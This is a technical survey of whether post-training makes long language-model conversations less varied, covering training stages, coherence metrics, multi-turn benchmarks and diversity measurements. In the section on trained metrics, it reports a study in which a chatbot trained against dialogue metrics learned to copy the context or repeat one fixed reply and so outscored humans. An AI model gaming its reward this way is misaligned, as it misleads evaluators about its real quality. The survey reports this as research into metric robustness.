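# Does post-training flatten long conversations with language models?

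## Post-training and what a flat conversation is

A language model is a program that estimates how likely each token (a word or part of a word) is to come next in a text. It writes by repeatedly choosing a token using these estimates. Developers make a conversational model in two stages. They first train a base model to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code. They then post-train it, which means all the later training that turns it into an assistant such as ChatGPT. Post-trained models are easier to use and usually more accurate, but they give more uniform answers than their base models when given the same prompt many times. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras found this in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) on most of the tasks they tried, from summaries to stories.

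Those were single prompts. Whether post-training also flattens a conversation of twenty or fifty turns is a separate question, and answering it requires a measurable definition of "flat". Here, flattening means a loss of variation in a stated feature of conversation, measured against a stated baseline.

### From base model to assistant

*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) used trip-planning conversations in which one person, the traveller, has a private list of wishes. In one, the planner opened with "Hi, how are you doing today?" The real traveller replied, "Great, I'm alright! Thanks." A base model writing the traveller's line produced "I am doing great. Thanks." An instruction-tuned model wrote that it was good, was in town for the day, and wanted recommendations for places with outdoor seating and COVID precautions,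 which was an item on the list.

The base model continued the text in a typical way, and the instruction-tuned model proceeded with the task. It is not obvious which line is flatter, because the second is longer and shows more initiative but is less like a person's answer to "how are you".

Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning or SFT, is usually the first step in post-training. Developers collect prompts paired with the responses they want and train the base model on them, using the same next-token objective as in pretraining. The *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter of the RLHF Book, an online textbook on post-training, gives an example. After "What is the capital of France?" a base model might continue the pattern with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, while an instruction-tuned model answers Paris. Developers normally leave the user's words out of the training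 loss, so this stage trains the model to produce only the assistant's side of a conversation.

The training data also has a fixed format, the chat template, which wraps every message in special markers that show the speaker's role (system, user or assistant) and where the message ends. A prompt closes with the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model then generates until it produces the end marker. The sample template in the RLHF Book raises an error if user and assistant do not strictly alternate. Strict alternation limits an assistant's initiative, whatever its training, because the assistant cannot send a second message unprompted or leave a user's message unanswered.

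Preference optimisation follows. In its classic form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators see two responses to one prompt and pick the better. Developers train a reward model r on these choices so that the probability of response A beating response B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any difference in score into a number between 0 and 1. They then adjust the language model π to maximise

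E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is the prompt and y is the response. The KL term measures how far the model has moved from π_ref, the model before this stage, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalised. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is designed to optimise the same objective without a separate reward model, by raising the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones. Both methods tend to concentrate probability on fewer responses.

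The last common stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where an automatic check, such as whether a sum is right, determines the reward. Recipes differ considerably in size and order. In *Lecture 1* of a course on post-training, Lambert says OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) used about 10,000 instruction examples and 100,000 preference comparisons, while the open Tülu 3 (2024) used about a million of each. According to *Represented but misread* (2026), the developers of Apertus 1.5 ran reinforcement learning before DPO.

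In RLHF as Lambert describes it, each reward is for a single response to a prompt drawn from a dataset. The prompt may contain earlier turns, so an annotator can mark down a reply that repeats them. But the reward does not cover the later turns that the reply leads to, which matters especially for long conversations. Lambert lists multi-turn reinforcement learning among the developments of 2026.

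### Five kinds of flattening

A conversation can lose variation in at least five ways, and each calls for different material.

| What is lost | What a researcher compares | What flatness looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Next-turn diversity | Many replies by one model to the same conversation | The replies are near-copies of one another |
| Turn-to-turn variation | Successive turns by one speaker in one conversation | Each turn does what the last one did, in similar words |
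| Topic development | The subject matter from beginning to end | Nothing new comes in, or new matter never builds on old |
| Initiative | Which speaker asks, proposes and opens topics | The model responds and never steers |
| Difference of register | Conversations in different situations | A condolence and a tax question get the same style |

The first two are easy to confuse, but two invented conversations show that they are independent. Suppose a woman tells a model that she is restoring her grandfather's bicycle. The first reply asks what colour it used to be, the second warns her against the polish she has just mentioned, the third digresses to postwar steel shortages, and the fourth is a joke about the saddle. This conversation isn't monotonous. But if she starts again the next day with the same words and gets the same four replies in the same order, word for word, the model has no next-turn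 diversity.

Now suppose a man tells a different model that he has failed his driving test. On Monday every reply consists of sympathy and some tips. On Tuesday, after the same opening message, every reply is a question about how he felt, and on Wednesday every reply is an anecdote about somebody else who failed. The opening replies are diverse, but turn-to-turn variation is low in all three conversations, and each is dull by the fourth turn.

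The second case is tricky to measure because next-turn diversity depends on where in a conversation one samples it. If a researcher freezes Monday's conversation after four turns and samples the fifth reply many times, the model may well return sympathy and tips every time, because it follows the pattern of the earlier turns. *Exploring and Controlling Diversity in LLM-Agent Conversation* (2024) avoids this problem by comparing whole dialogues from ten simulations of each starting state.

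Even within a single row of the table, studies measure different things. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) compares six studies of diversity after post-training. Among them, Lake and colleagues (2025) found that alignment reduces the variety between responses but makes each response longer, with more perspectives in it. Guo and colleagues (2025) found that instruction tuning tends to increase variety of vocabulary but reduce variety of syntax and meaning. The same training can therefore make a model more or less diverse, depending on the measure. A loss of diversity is not always a fault, since, as Dhingra points out, a question about the capital of France should get the same answer each time.

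### Three comparisons

To attribute a change to post-training, researchers have to compare a post-trained model with its own base model, because the two share an architecture and pretraining data. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) therefore compares official base models with their official instruction-tuned versions. Some developers release a checkpoint after every stage, which lets researchers see at which stage a change happens. Karouzos and colleagues compared 13 versions of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, in this way. Some of these versions went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, without instruction tuning.

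Comparing a matched pair doesn't show whether the base model was good at conversation to begin with. *The Oracle Has Spoken* (2025) examines dialogue in Pythia, a family of mostly small base models, whose replies tended to be repetitive and add nothing to the prompt. Fine-tuning more than doubled the diversity of their replies, from 0.25–0.35 to nearly the level of the reference answers (0.65–0.82), so simple post-training made these models' conversations less flat. Larger base models do better, but some of their variety still comes from errors, and part of the variety that Karouzos and colleagues saw disappear in post-training consisted of wrong answers.

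Comparing models with people shows whether a conversation is flat by the standard that matters to most users, but not why it is flat. In *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue*, Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) measured how often a supportive move, such as giving advice or validating a feeling, reappears in the supporter's next turn. The probability was 0.50 to 0.56 for three assistant models and 0.27 for people. This is direct evidence about variation between turns in real conversations. But the study had no base model, so the repetition could come from pretraining, post-training or users' requests. The human and model conversations also came from different collections, with different people seeking support.

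The third comparison, between early and late turns, is needed to distinguish a model that starts flat from one that becomes flat. *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (2025) reports that many conversations between two models became repetitive after some steps, and that this repetition then led to more. A cap of 50 tokens per message, which often cut sentences short, may have contributed. Human conversations also change between early and late turns, so a trend in a model should be compared with the trend in humans or a base model. *DigitalCoach* (2026) found that people coaching someone through a computer task shortened their turns as the dialogue went on, while models in the same role did not.

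When comparing early and late turns, it also matters who wrote the earlier ones. In *Beyond Single-Turn*, a survey of multi-turn research, Li, Shen and colleagues (2025) distinguish static tests, in which the model adds a reply to a fixed transcript, from interactive ones, in which each reply affects what comes next. A model replying at turn 30 of a transcript written by people can draw on 29 turns of varied human writing. If the model tends to flatten conversations by repeating itself, a static test will miss most of that effect. Zhan and colleagues left newly generated replies out of their repetition analysis for this reason. Kang and colleagues, by contrast, used fixed transcripts throughout, which suits their question about the next turn but doesn't show what happens over a whole conversation.

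### Confounds

Base and post-trained models need different prompts. Kang and colleagues gave their base models a bare transcript that ended with the next speaker's label. They gave the instruction-tuned models the transcript and an instruction to continue as the user, writing only the next utterance. This is sensible because each kind of model received the input it handles best, but the measured gap therefore combines the effect of training with the effect of the prompt. Giving both kinds of model the chat template would not be fairer, because the template's special tokens are untrained in Llama 3's base model, and the developers of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, recommend a different format for that model.

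The template may cause some of the flatness. *The Price of Format* (2025) reports that structured chat templates make the output of instruction-tuned models significantly less varied in meaning and topic. Sampling settings also affect variety. Karouzos and colleagues sampled every model at a temperature of 0.6 (lower temperatures favour more likely tokens), although the recommended setting for the base model is 1.0. Using the same temperature keeps the comparison controlled, but it probably understates how varied the base model's output is in normal use.

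Assistants also write longer turns. In *Beyond "Just Style"*, Lambert prints two answers to the same question from versions of Tülu 3, before and after DPO. The information is similar, but the first answer is four paragraphs of prose, while the second is considerably longer and adds numbered points and bold headings. He attributes the extra length to annotators, who on average prefer answers that look complete. Length distorts measures of repetition. A turn that sympathises, informs, advises and asks a question can overlap with the next turn in more ways than "oh no, what happened?" can, so a long-winded speaker can score as repetitive without being stuck. The effect is not universal, since output length did not explain which models were more diverse in the single-prompt tests of Karouzos and colleagues.

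Human conversation is a fair baseline only where the people have the same task as the model, as the coaches in *DigitalCoach* did. Friends chatting or strangers on Reddit are not doing an assistant's job, and a helper who kept changing the subject would be a poor one. Kang and colleagues instead put the models in the user's role. That makes the comparison with people fair, but the results describe assistants imitating users and may not carry over to assistants in their usual role.

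The last confound is that base checkpoints of the leading closed models are not public, so matched pairs of base and post-trained models come from open-weight models, most of them much smaller. Kang and colleagues used models with 7 to 24 billion parameters. Outside researchers can compare the most widely used assistants with people, and the assistants' early turns with their late ones, but they cannot measure what post-training changed.

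## Coherence metrics and long-conversation benchmarks

Coherence metrics and long-conversation benchmarks seem relevant to flat conversations, but neither measures flattening directly. Coherence metrics score how well a turn fits what came before it, and several give their best scores to speakers who repeat themselves. Long-conversation benchmarks test what a model can still do after many turns.

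### Similarity between turns

The simplest coherence metrics use embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a word or passage, and passages with similar meanings have embeddings that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures this: it is 1 when two embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. *Better Conversations by Modeling, Filtering, and Optimizing for Coherence and Diversity* (2018) defines the coherence of a response as

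C(x, y) = cos(x_emb, y_emb)

Here x is the preceding dialogue, y is the response, and each embedding is a weighted average over the words. For whole dialogues, *Dialogue Coherence Assessment Without Explicit Dialogue Act Labels* (2019) includes a baseline that averages the cosine similarity of adjacent turns. The paper tests whether a metric ranks a dialogue above an altered copy of it.

Both formulas give a speaker a higher score for staying close to what somebody has just said. They are good at detecting replies unrelated to the conversation, but they have no penalty for being too close, so a speaker who repeats the previous turn word for word gets the maximum score of 1.

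People prefer replies that are close in meaning to the previous turn, up to a point. *Evaluating Coherence in Dialogue Systems using Entailment* (2019) reports a correlation of −0.404 between human ratings of a reply and its semantic distance from the most recent turn, on dialogue from film and television subtitles. Closer replies therefore tended to get better ratings, but distance accounts for only about 16% of the variation (the square of 0.404). This moderate correlation also doesn't show that the closest possible reply would be the best one.

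Metrics based on similarity can score newer models above people. *Human and LLM Facilitation in Collaborative Design Meetings* (2026) compares 199 turns by people leading design meetings with the turns that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct produced in the same contexts. The human turns were further from the context (0.742, against 0.593 for the model), so a metric that penalizes distance would score the model higher. Some of the difference may be due to length, since the model's turns averaged 38.5 words and the human turns 23.5. The comparison also has no base model, so it can't show whether post-training contributed to the difference.

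### Average jumps and uneven jumps

An average over turns also hides how a conversation's topic changes over time. Suppose a researcher measures the distance between successive turns and calls each distance a topic jump. One conversation has jumps of 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3, and another has jumps of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9. The mean is 0.3 in both, so they get the same average coherence score, even though the first drifts at a constant rate and the second stays near one subject before moving sharply away from it.

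The coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean, distinguishes the two conversations. In the first, every jump equals the mean, so the standard deviation and the coefficient are both 0. In the second, the jumps differ from the mean by −0.2 three times and by 0.6 once. The squares of these differences average 0.12, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.35 and a coefficient of about 1.15.

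The coefficient is only useful alongside the mean. Jumps of 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.09 also give 1.15, although that conversation stays close to one subject. The coefficient also ignores order, so a change of subject at the start counts the same as one at the end. It doesn't distinguish a conversation that keeps moving to new subjects from one that alternates between two, since both can consist of equal jumps. Its highest possible value grows with the number of jumps (√(n − 1) for n jumps), so researchers should compare conversations of the same length.

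Some evidence suggests that models move between meanings in more even steps than people do, but it comes from a task that isn't dialogue. In *Comparing Semantic Navigation in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026), people and three assistant models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o) retrieved series of items from memory or training. People took larger steps in meaning between items, and their step sizes were less predictable. If the same holds in conversation, models would score as more coherent on average similarity, and that measure would not capture the difference in regularity.

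### Information flow

A more elaborate approach is to ask how far a turn should move the conversation, and in which direction. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Conversations Are Not Flat*, built a model called DialoFlow for this purpose. ("Flat" in their title describes the usual way of giving a model its dialogue history, as one long string. It has nothing to do with dullness.)

DialoFlow represents the dialogue before turn k as a vector C_k. The semantic influence of turn k is the change it makes to that vector:

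I_k = C_(k+1) − C_k

A further component predicts the next vector from all the earlier ones, which gives a predicted influence I′_k. Li, Zhang and colleagues trained DialoFlow on Reddit discussions, so the prediction stands for how a conversation between people would normally move at that point. They then score a chatbot's turn by comparing its actual influence with the predicted one:

s_k = cos(I′_k, I_k) · min(‖I′_k‖, ‖I_k‖) / max(‖I′_k‖, ‖I_k‖)

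The cosine compares the directions of the two changes, and the fraction compares their sizes. The Flow score combines the values for all M of the chatbot's turns:

Flow score = 2^(−(1/M) Σ log((s_k + 1)/2))

Lower is better, and a chatbot that matched every prediction exactly would score 1.

The Flow score rewards expected change rather than closeness. A turn that moves the conversation in the predicted direction, but only half as far as predicted, gets s = 0.5, so the metric can penalize a reply that adds too little. But it also penalizes surprises. A good joke or a well-timed digression that moves at right angles to the prediction gets s = 0, and a speaker gets the best possible score only if every turn matches the prediction.

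Li, Zhang and colleagues tested the Flow score on 2,200 conversations between people and 11 chatbots. The chatbots' average Flow scores and average human ratings had an absolute correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.12 for perplexity, a measure of how improbable the words are under a language model. Flow also gave 200 conversations between people a better score (1.333) than the best chatbot (1.396), where lower is better. FED, an earlier metric, ranked the human conversations below all 11 chatbots. These are good results for a metric of this kind, but a correlation over 11 averages is weak evidence of its accuracy on single conversations, and the chatbots all predate ChatGPT.

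### Trained metrics and model judges

The third family consists of models that read a context and a reply and output a score. Early ones were small models trained to do this, and their scores correlated fairly well with human judgements. *Probing the Robustness of Trained Metrics for Conversational Dialogue Systems* (Deriu, Tuggener and colleagues, 2022) tested how easily a chatbot could exploit such metrics by training Blenderbot with reinforcement learning, using the metric's score as the reward. This resembles RLHF with the metric as the reward model, but the published algorithm has no KL term to keep the chatbot near its starting point.

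The chatbot typically ended up copying parts of the context, giving the same reply whatever the context, or filling a template with words from the context. On DailyDialog, a collection of everyday conversations, copying the context outscored human replies on five of the six metrics. On one of these five, copying scored 0.811, compared with 0.409 for human replies.

The fixed replies show even more clearly that a metric can miss flatness. On conversations about emotional experiences, the winning reply for one metric was an expression of sympathy followed by "What happened, if you don't mind me asking?" It scored 0.333, while human replies scored 0.264. A chatbot that gave this reply at every turn would have no next-turn diversity and no turn-to-turn variation, but it would still outscore people because the metric grades each reply separately.

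Researchers now mostly use large language models as judges, with written instructions. These may be harder to fool. One way to check is to have them score altered dialogues like those in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Effectiveness of Large Language Models* (2023), in which the chatbot repeats its own words or the other speaker's, or gives generic replies. A judge that doesn't lower its score for these has the same weakness as the older metrics.

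### Coherence before and after fine-tuning

*The Oracle Has Spoken*, the study of dialogue in Pythia, applies model judges to matched pairs. It covers five model sizes, from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For fine-tuning, the researchers sampled 10,000 conversations each from Dolly, Open Assistant and ShareGPT. Human annotators wrote some of this material, and some came from ChatGPT. The researchers trained for ten passes through the data and kept the version that did best on held-out conversations.

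Three judges then scored the replies. UniEval is a fairly small model that estimates whether a text has a specified quality. Themis, a version of Llama 3 8B trained on 58 evaluation datasets, scores from 1 to 5. GPT-4 rated turn-taking, recognition of the user's intent and two other skills. The table gives one score from each judge for the replies before and after fine-tuning.

| Pythia size | UniEval: coherence | Themis: interestingness | GPT-4: turn-taking |
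|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | 0.58 → 0.87 | 1.00 → 1.58 | 1.02 → 2.29 |
| 410M | 0.85 → 0.95 | 1.14 → 2.88 | 1.24 → 5.08 |
| 1.4B | 0.79 → 0.96 | 1.21 → 3.41 | 1.11 → 6.36 |
| 2.8B | 0.87 → 0.96 | 1.69 → 3.60 | 1.79 → 6.50 |
| 6.9B | 0.89 → 0.96 | 1.67 → 3.78 | 1.82 → 7.25 |

Fine-tuning affected the scores far more than model size did. After fine-tuning, UniEval's coherence score reached 0.95 at 410 million parameters and rose by only 0.01 in models up to 17 times larger. The scores from Themis and GPT-4 leveled off more slowly. One score, groundedness, which measures overlap with any background text in the prompt, fell from 0.87 to 0.63 in the largest model. The researchers suspect this was partly because the background texts were very long.

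The study's findings on reliability are as important as the scores. Each judge's scores for different qualities were highly correlated. The correlation was 0.99 between UniEval's naturalness and understandability scores, 0.83 to 0.93 among the four Themis scores, and 0.90 to 0.99 among the four GPT-4 scores. All aspects of dialogue may improve together, but GPT-4 gave its four ratings in a single response, so the ratings may reflect one overall impression. Agreement between judges was weaker. UniEval's coherence score had a correlation of only 0.35 with the Themis score for maintaining context, although the two names suggest much the same thing.

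Two simple word measures, the ratio of distinct words to total words in each reply and the overlap between the reply and the prompt, together accounted for 51% of the variation in GPT-4's turn-taking score and 22% of the variation in its intent score. The base models tended to repeat themselves, so much of the apparent gain in conversational skill may come from the fine-tuned models no longer doing so. The scores also cover only single replies from models after supervised fine-tuning, so they cannot show whether these models varied from turn to turn or how preference optimisation would have affected them.

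A preference for coherence can also enter the training data. *ConsistentChat* (Chen, Guan and colleagues, 2025) treats topic drift as a defect of existing datasets and presents about 15,000 generated conversations designed to avoid it. Each conversation follows one of nine planned courses, such as diagnosing a problem and then solving it. A model first writes all the user's questions, then all the assistant's replies in one pass. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on this data raised its consistency score, as judged by two larger models, from 4.87 to 6.93 out of 10.

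Fine-tuning the same model on real users' conversations from an online chatbot arena raised its score only to 5.48, and for Qwen 2.5 7B the same data lowered the score from 6.36 to 6.09. It's unclear why. Real users change the subject, which a judge of consistency may count as a fault, but the replies also came from many chatbots of uneven quality. In the planned conversations, the user's questions are fixed before the assistant replies, so no reply in the data changes where the conversation goes, a drawback that a consistency score does not measure.

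### TurnWise

Long-conversation benchmarks mostly test whether a model still gives good answers late in a conversation. *TURNWISE* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) separates this from general ability. It takes prompts from AlpacaEval, an existing single-turn test, and places each at the end of a conversation with up to eight user turns. The earlier turns are on related topics, but each is complete in itself, so the last prompt means the same with or without them. GPT-4 wrote the assistant's earlier replies, so every model gets the same history.

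The benchmark has two scores, both based on GPT-4.1's judgments. The absolute score is how often a model's answer at the end of the conversation beats GPT-4's answer to the same prompt without the conversation. The self score is how often it beats the model's own answer to the prompt without the conversation, so a score below 50% means the conversation made the model's answers worse. Of ten chat models, only Qwen 3 8B scored above 50%, at 53.2%. GPT-5.2 scored 47.6%, GPT-5 Chat 40.2% and Olmo 3.1 32B 34.0%.

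Graf and colleagues then added synthetic multi-turn conversations to the post-training of Olmo 3 7B, either as further instruction tuning or in the DPO data. The single-turn column below is the AlpacaEval win rate.

| Training | Single-turn | Multi-turn (absolute) | Gap | Self score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning only | 23.9 | 10.0 | −13.9 | 30.1 |
| With 10,000 multi-turn conversations | 25.1 | 24.1 | −1.0 | 42.9 |
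| DPO on single-turn pairs only | 42.8 | 37.4 | −5.4 | 35.0 |
| With 20,000 multi-turn conversations | 44.7 | 43.4 | −1.3 | 44.2 |

Multi-turn data nearly closed the gap in both cases. The extra instruction tuning lowered the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 66.7 to 61.4, while DPO had almost no side effects. Ordinary DPO, without multi-turn data, also narrowed the gap from 13.9 points to 5.4, so this later step of post-training made the model better at long conversations by this measure.

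Only part of the gain came from the extra turns. Graf and colleagues repeated the instruction tuning with a mixed set of 10,000 synthetic conversations, and then with the same conversations cut down to one turn. The full conversations raised the self score from 30.1 to 41.9 and the single turns raised it to 40.2, so most of the benefit on that score came from more chat data of any kind. The extra turns mattered more on the absolute score, which rose from 10.0 to 20.7 with the full conversations and to 16.9 with single turns.

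Graf and colleagues found that the absolute win rate fell as the number of turns increased. Multi-turn training raised the win rate at every length and, in their words, "flattens the decay of performance". This refers to the graph of win rate against turns, where a steep line means that a model's eighth answer is much worse than its first. A flatter line means that quality drops less, so flattening the decay is an improvement. The graph doesn't measure whether the conversation itself is flat. A model's line could be level even if its eight excellent answers all had the same opening, the same bullet points and the same closing offer of help.

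### Getting lost in conversation

In TurnWise, the last prompt contains everything the model needs, but real users often reveal what they want bit by bit. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) measured how this affects accuracy. They took 90 to 120 instructions for each of six tasks: writing Python code, database queries, calls to software tools, solutions to school maths problems, captions for tables, and summaries of documents. They split each instruction into "shards" that each contain one piece of information. In one maths problem, the user first asks how much profit a friend made on a house, and only later mentions the purchase price, the cost of repairs and the rise in value.

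GPT-4o-mini simulated the user. It revealed at most one shard per turn, choosing the one that best fitted the conversation, such as one that answered the assistant's question. The assistant could attempt an answer at any turn and was scored on its best attempt, which gave it an advantage over the single-turn condition, where it had one attempt. Laban and colleagues ran 15 models ten times on each instruction, for more than 200,000 conversations in all.

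On average, models scored 39% lower with shards than with the full instruction. This drop is relative to each model's score with the full instruction, averaged over the tasks. GPT-4.1, for example, fell from 93.0 to 46.0 on database queries and from 96.6 to 72.6 on code. Models kept 95% of their performance when they received all the shards at once in a list, so the rewording of the instructions did not cause the drop.

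Laban and colleagues use the ten runs to separate the loss into a drop in aptitude and a rise in unreliability. They define aptitude as a model's 90th-percentile score on an instruction, roughly its best run, and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude fell by 16% and unreliability rose by 112%. When an instruction was split into shards, a model's good and bad runs on it were on average 50 points apart.

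They trace the problem to models attempting a full answer too early, filling the gaps with assumptions, and then relying on their own earlier attempts when new information arrived, which made the answers long and "bloated". Simple remedies helped only partly. Repeating all the earlier shards at each turn improved results by 15–20%, and warning the model that the instructions would be incomplete improved them by about 1%. With the temperature set to 0, unreliability was still 30 points.

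Later work suggests that the loss can be reduced. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, attribute it to a breakdown in communication with the user. They reduced it considerably by having another component rewrite the user's messages as explicit instructions. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces*, found drops of up to 65%, and reduced them by training a model to keep a short running summary in place of the whole history. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports that training a model on its own single-turn answers, and on examples of waiting to answer until the information is complete, removes most of the loss in five models.

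### Other benchmarks and current scores

According to the survey by Li and colleagues, MT-Eval (2024) has 168 dialogues of about seven turns each. They contain four kinds of request: following up on an answer, refining an earlier request, expanding on a topic and recalling something from an earlier turn. Most models did worse on these dialogues than on comparable single turns. Graf and colleagues now consider MT-Eval nearly saturated, along with the older two-turn MT-Bench, on which the best models score above 9 out of 10.

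MultiChallenge, a harder benchmark, tests whether a model uses facts from earlier turns, keeps to earlier instructions, stays consistent with its own replies and reliably edits successive versions of a text. Scale Labs, which runs the leaderboard, lists GPT 6.1 Sol first with 81.95%, followed by Gemini 4 Argon with 78.70% and Muse Spark with 75.52%. In an earlier Scale Labs ranking, a preview of Gemini 3 Pro had the top score, 65.67%, and editing versions was the hardest of the four skills. A model judge answers a specific yes-or-no question about each conversation, such as whether any of the suggested desserts contains nuts. Scale Labs found that model judges agreed with experienced human raters 93% of the time when given such questions and 36% of the time when given only the conversation. Separating one quality from another proved very hard in the Pythia study, so narrow questions like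 these look like a better way to use model judges.

LoCoMo is mainly a test of memory, with questions about dialogues that stretch over many separate sessions.

*Hy-MultiTurn* (Ye, Tao and colleagues, 2026), one of the newer benchmarks, has conversations of up to 76 turns. Its 209 tasks, all in Chinese, are based on kinds of failure found in the records of a large chatbot. In one task, the user complains early on about cat hair on the couch and, more than 40 turns later, asks for flowers for the home. A good answer leaves out lilies, which are poisonous to cats. GPT-5.5 did best of the 22 configurations tested, but only 41.1% of its responses met every requirement. With partial credit, it scored 77.2%.

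### Why falling accuracy is not flattening

Accuracy and flatness can vary independently. A model could answer 30 tax questions correctly but give every answer a summary, three bullet points and an offer of further help. The conversation would be flat even though the model's accuracy never fell. Another model could ask about the user's plans, tell a story and remember a joke from the second turn, but forget that the user has a cat and recommend lilies, which are poisonous to cats. That mistake would lower its accuracy without making the conversation flat.

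The design of the benchmarks widens this separation. In the refinement task of MT-Eval, each turn adds another instruction, so later replies have more requirements to meet. Chen and colleagues tested eight models on it and found that scores declined as the instructions accumulated, but some decline would occur even if the models' behaviour didn't change. Hy-MultiTurn uses changes of subject as distractors. Ye and colleagues inserted between 5 and more than 40 irrelevant turns into each dialogue and checked that none of them altered the correct answer, so a model gains nothing by developing a new topic rather than ignoring it. Li and colleagues list the scoring criteria of 19 general benchmarks for multi-turn instructions, and none of the criteria is variation between a model's turns. The closest is creativity, one of six criteria in an extended version of MT-Bench.

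Laban and colleagues found that models were more variable in conversation in one respect. When they ran the same instruction ten times, the scores were spread twice as widely in conversation as in a single turn. Accuracy also fell, but a fall that comes with more variation between runs is poor evidence that the model's behaviour has become more uniform. The spread doesn't show that the conversations were lively either, because replies in a uniform style can still get varied scores.

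Laban and colleagues' finding that models keep reworking their first wrong answer may still be related to flattening. If successive attempts share most of their text, the model's responses will vary little from turn to turn. Testing this would require measuring the overlap between successive attempts in both base and post-trained models. Laban and colleagues measured correctness and length, and their 15 models did not include a base model paired with its post-trained version.

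## How varied the next turn is before and after post-training

A post-trained model usually gives more similar replies than its base model when each continues the same conversation several times. Kang and colleagues measured this on five collections of conversations. Three are open-ended and consist of Reddit threads and two sets of real users' chats with language models, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat. The other two involve tasks, with people looking for restaurants and sights in Cambridge in MultiWOZ and planning a trip in DialOp.

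The researchers stopped each conversation just before one person's turn and had every model write that turn eight times. They did this at 1,024 points in each open-ended collection, 807 in MultiWOZ and 306 in DialOp. Their full results cover six matched pairs of models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. The post-trained Qwen 3 models write out reasoning steps before they reply, and the researchers removed those steps before scoring.

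### Eight versions of one turn

Self-BLEU measures how much wording the eight versions share. It is based on BLEU, which scores a machine translation by counting the word sequences it shares with reference translations. Self-BLEU scores each version in the same way, using the other versions as references. A value near 0 means the versions share almost no phrases, and 1 means their wording is identical.

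The Vendi score measures variety of meaning. It starts from a matrix of the cosine similarities between the embeddings of all the versions. The eigenvalues λ_i of this matrix, scaled to add up to 1, describe how evenly the versions spread over different meanings:

Vendi = exp(−Σ λ_i log λ_i)

The result is an effective number of different replies. Eight replies with the same meaning score 1, and eight unrelated replies score 8. Four paraphrases of one idea and four of an unrelated idea would score about 2. The table shows both scores before and after post-training.

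| Pair | Self-BLEU, Reddit | Vendi, Reddit | Vendi, WildChat | Vendi, MultiWOZ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.01 → 0.05 | 6.4 → 4.8 | 6.1 → 4.8 | 5.1 → 3.7 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.02 → 0.08 | 6.2 → 5.1 | 6.0 → 5.5 | 5.1 → 3.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.01 → 0.17 | 6.5 → 4.4 | 6.0 → 4.0 | 5.0 → 2.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.01 → 0.20 | 6.4 → 4.1 | 6.1 → 4.0 | 4.9 → 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.01 → 0.30 | 6.5 → 3.5 | 6.1 → 3.4 | 5.1 → 2.4 |
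| Qwen 3 14B | 0.01 → 0.31 | 6.3 → 3.3 | 6.0 → 3.3 | 5.0 → 2.3 |

The Vendi score fell after post-training for all six pairs on all five collections. Self-BLEU rose in 29 of these 30 comparisons. The exception is Mistral on WildChat, where post-training reduced shared wording (from 0.09 to 0.06) but made the replies slightly closer in meaning.

The base models started from nearly the same level, but the size of the loss varied a lot. On Reddit, the Mistral model lost about one effective reply out of six, while the larger Qwen 3 model lost three. Developers' post-training recipes therefore seem to matter, but these pairs show only the start and end of post-training, and Karouzos and colleagues found that individual stages play distinct roles.

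The scores probably understate the loss, because Kang and colleagues removed exact duplicates before computing them. If a model gives one reply seven times and an unrelated reply once, the Vendi score is 2 without the duplicates but would be about 1.5 with them. If all eight replies are identical, only one remains, with nothing to compare it to, so the Self-BLEU average excludes that conversation.

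### Likelihood of human replies

Variety is only useful for imitating people if it resembles the variety of what people write. To test this, Kang and colleagues used perplexity, which for a reply of T tokens y_1 to y_T after a conversation c is

PPL = exp(−(1/T) Σ log p(y_t | c, y_1 … y_(t−1)))

A perplexity of 20 means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The researchers computed perplexity for the reply the person wrote and for one of the model's own replies, chosen at random. The logarithm of the second figure estimates the model's self-entropy, which is its average uncertainty per token about its own text. If a model had learned the distribution of human replies exactly, the two figures would match on average, because both replies would come from the same distribution.

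| Pair, on Reddit | Perplexity of human replies | Perplexity of own replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.2 → 23.2 | 19.3 → 6.9 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 10.7 → 13.4 | 17.2 → 10.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 14.7 → 36.8 | 17.9 → 2.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 12.9 → 32.2 | 16.5 → 2.8 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 14.5 → 129.9 | 23.3 → 3.8 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 13.3 → 86.0 | 21.2 → 3.3 |

After post-training, the larger Qwen 3 model's own words were about as hard for it to predict as a choice among three equally likely tokens, while words written by people were as hard to predict as a choice among 86. In every pair of models, the post-trained model gave human replies a lower probability than the base model did, on every collection.

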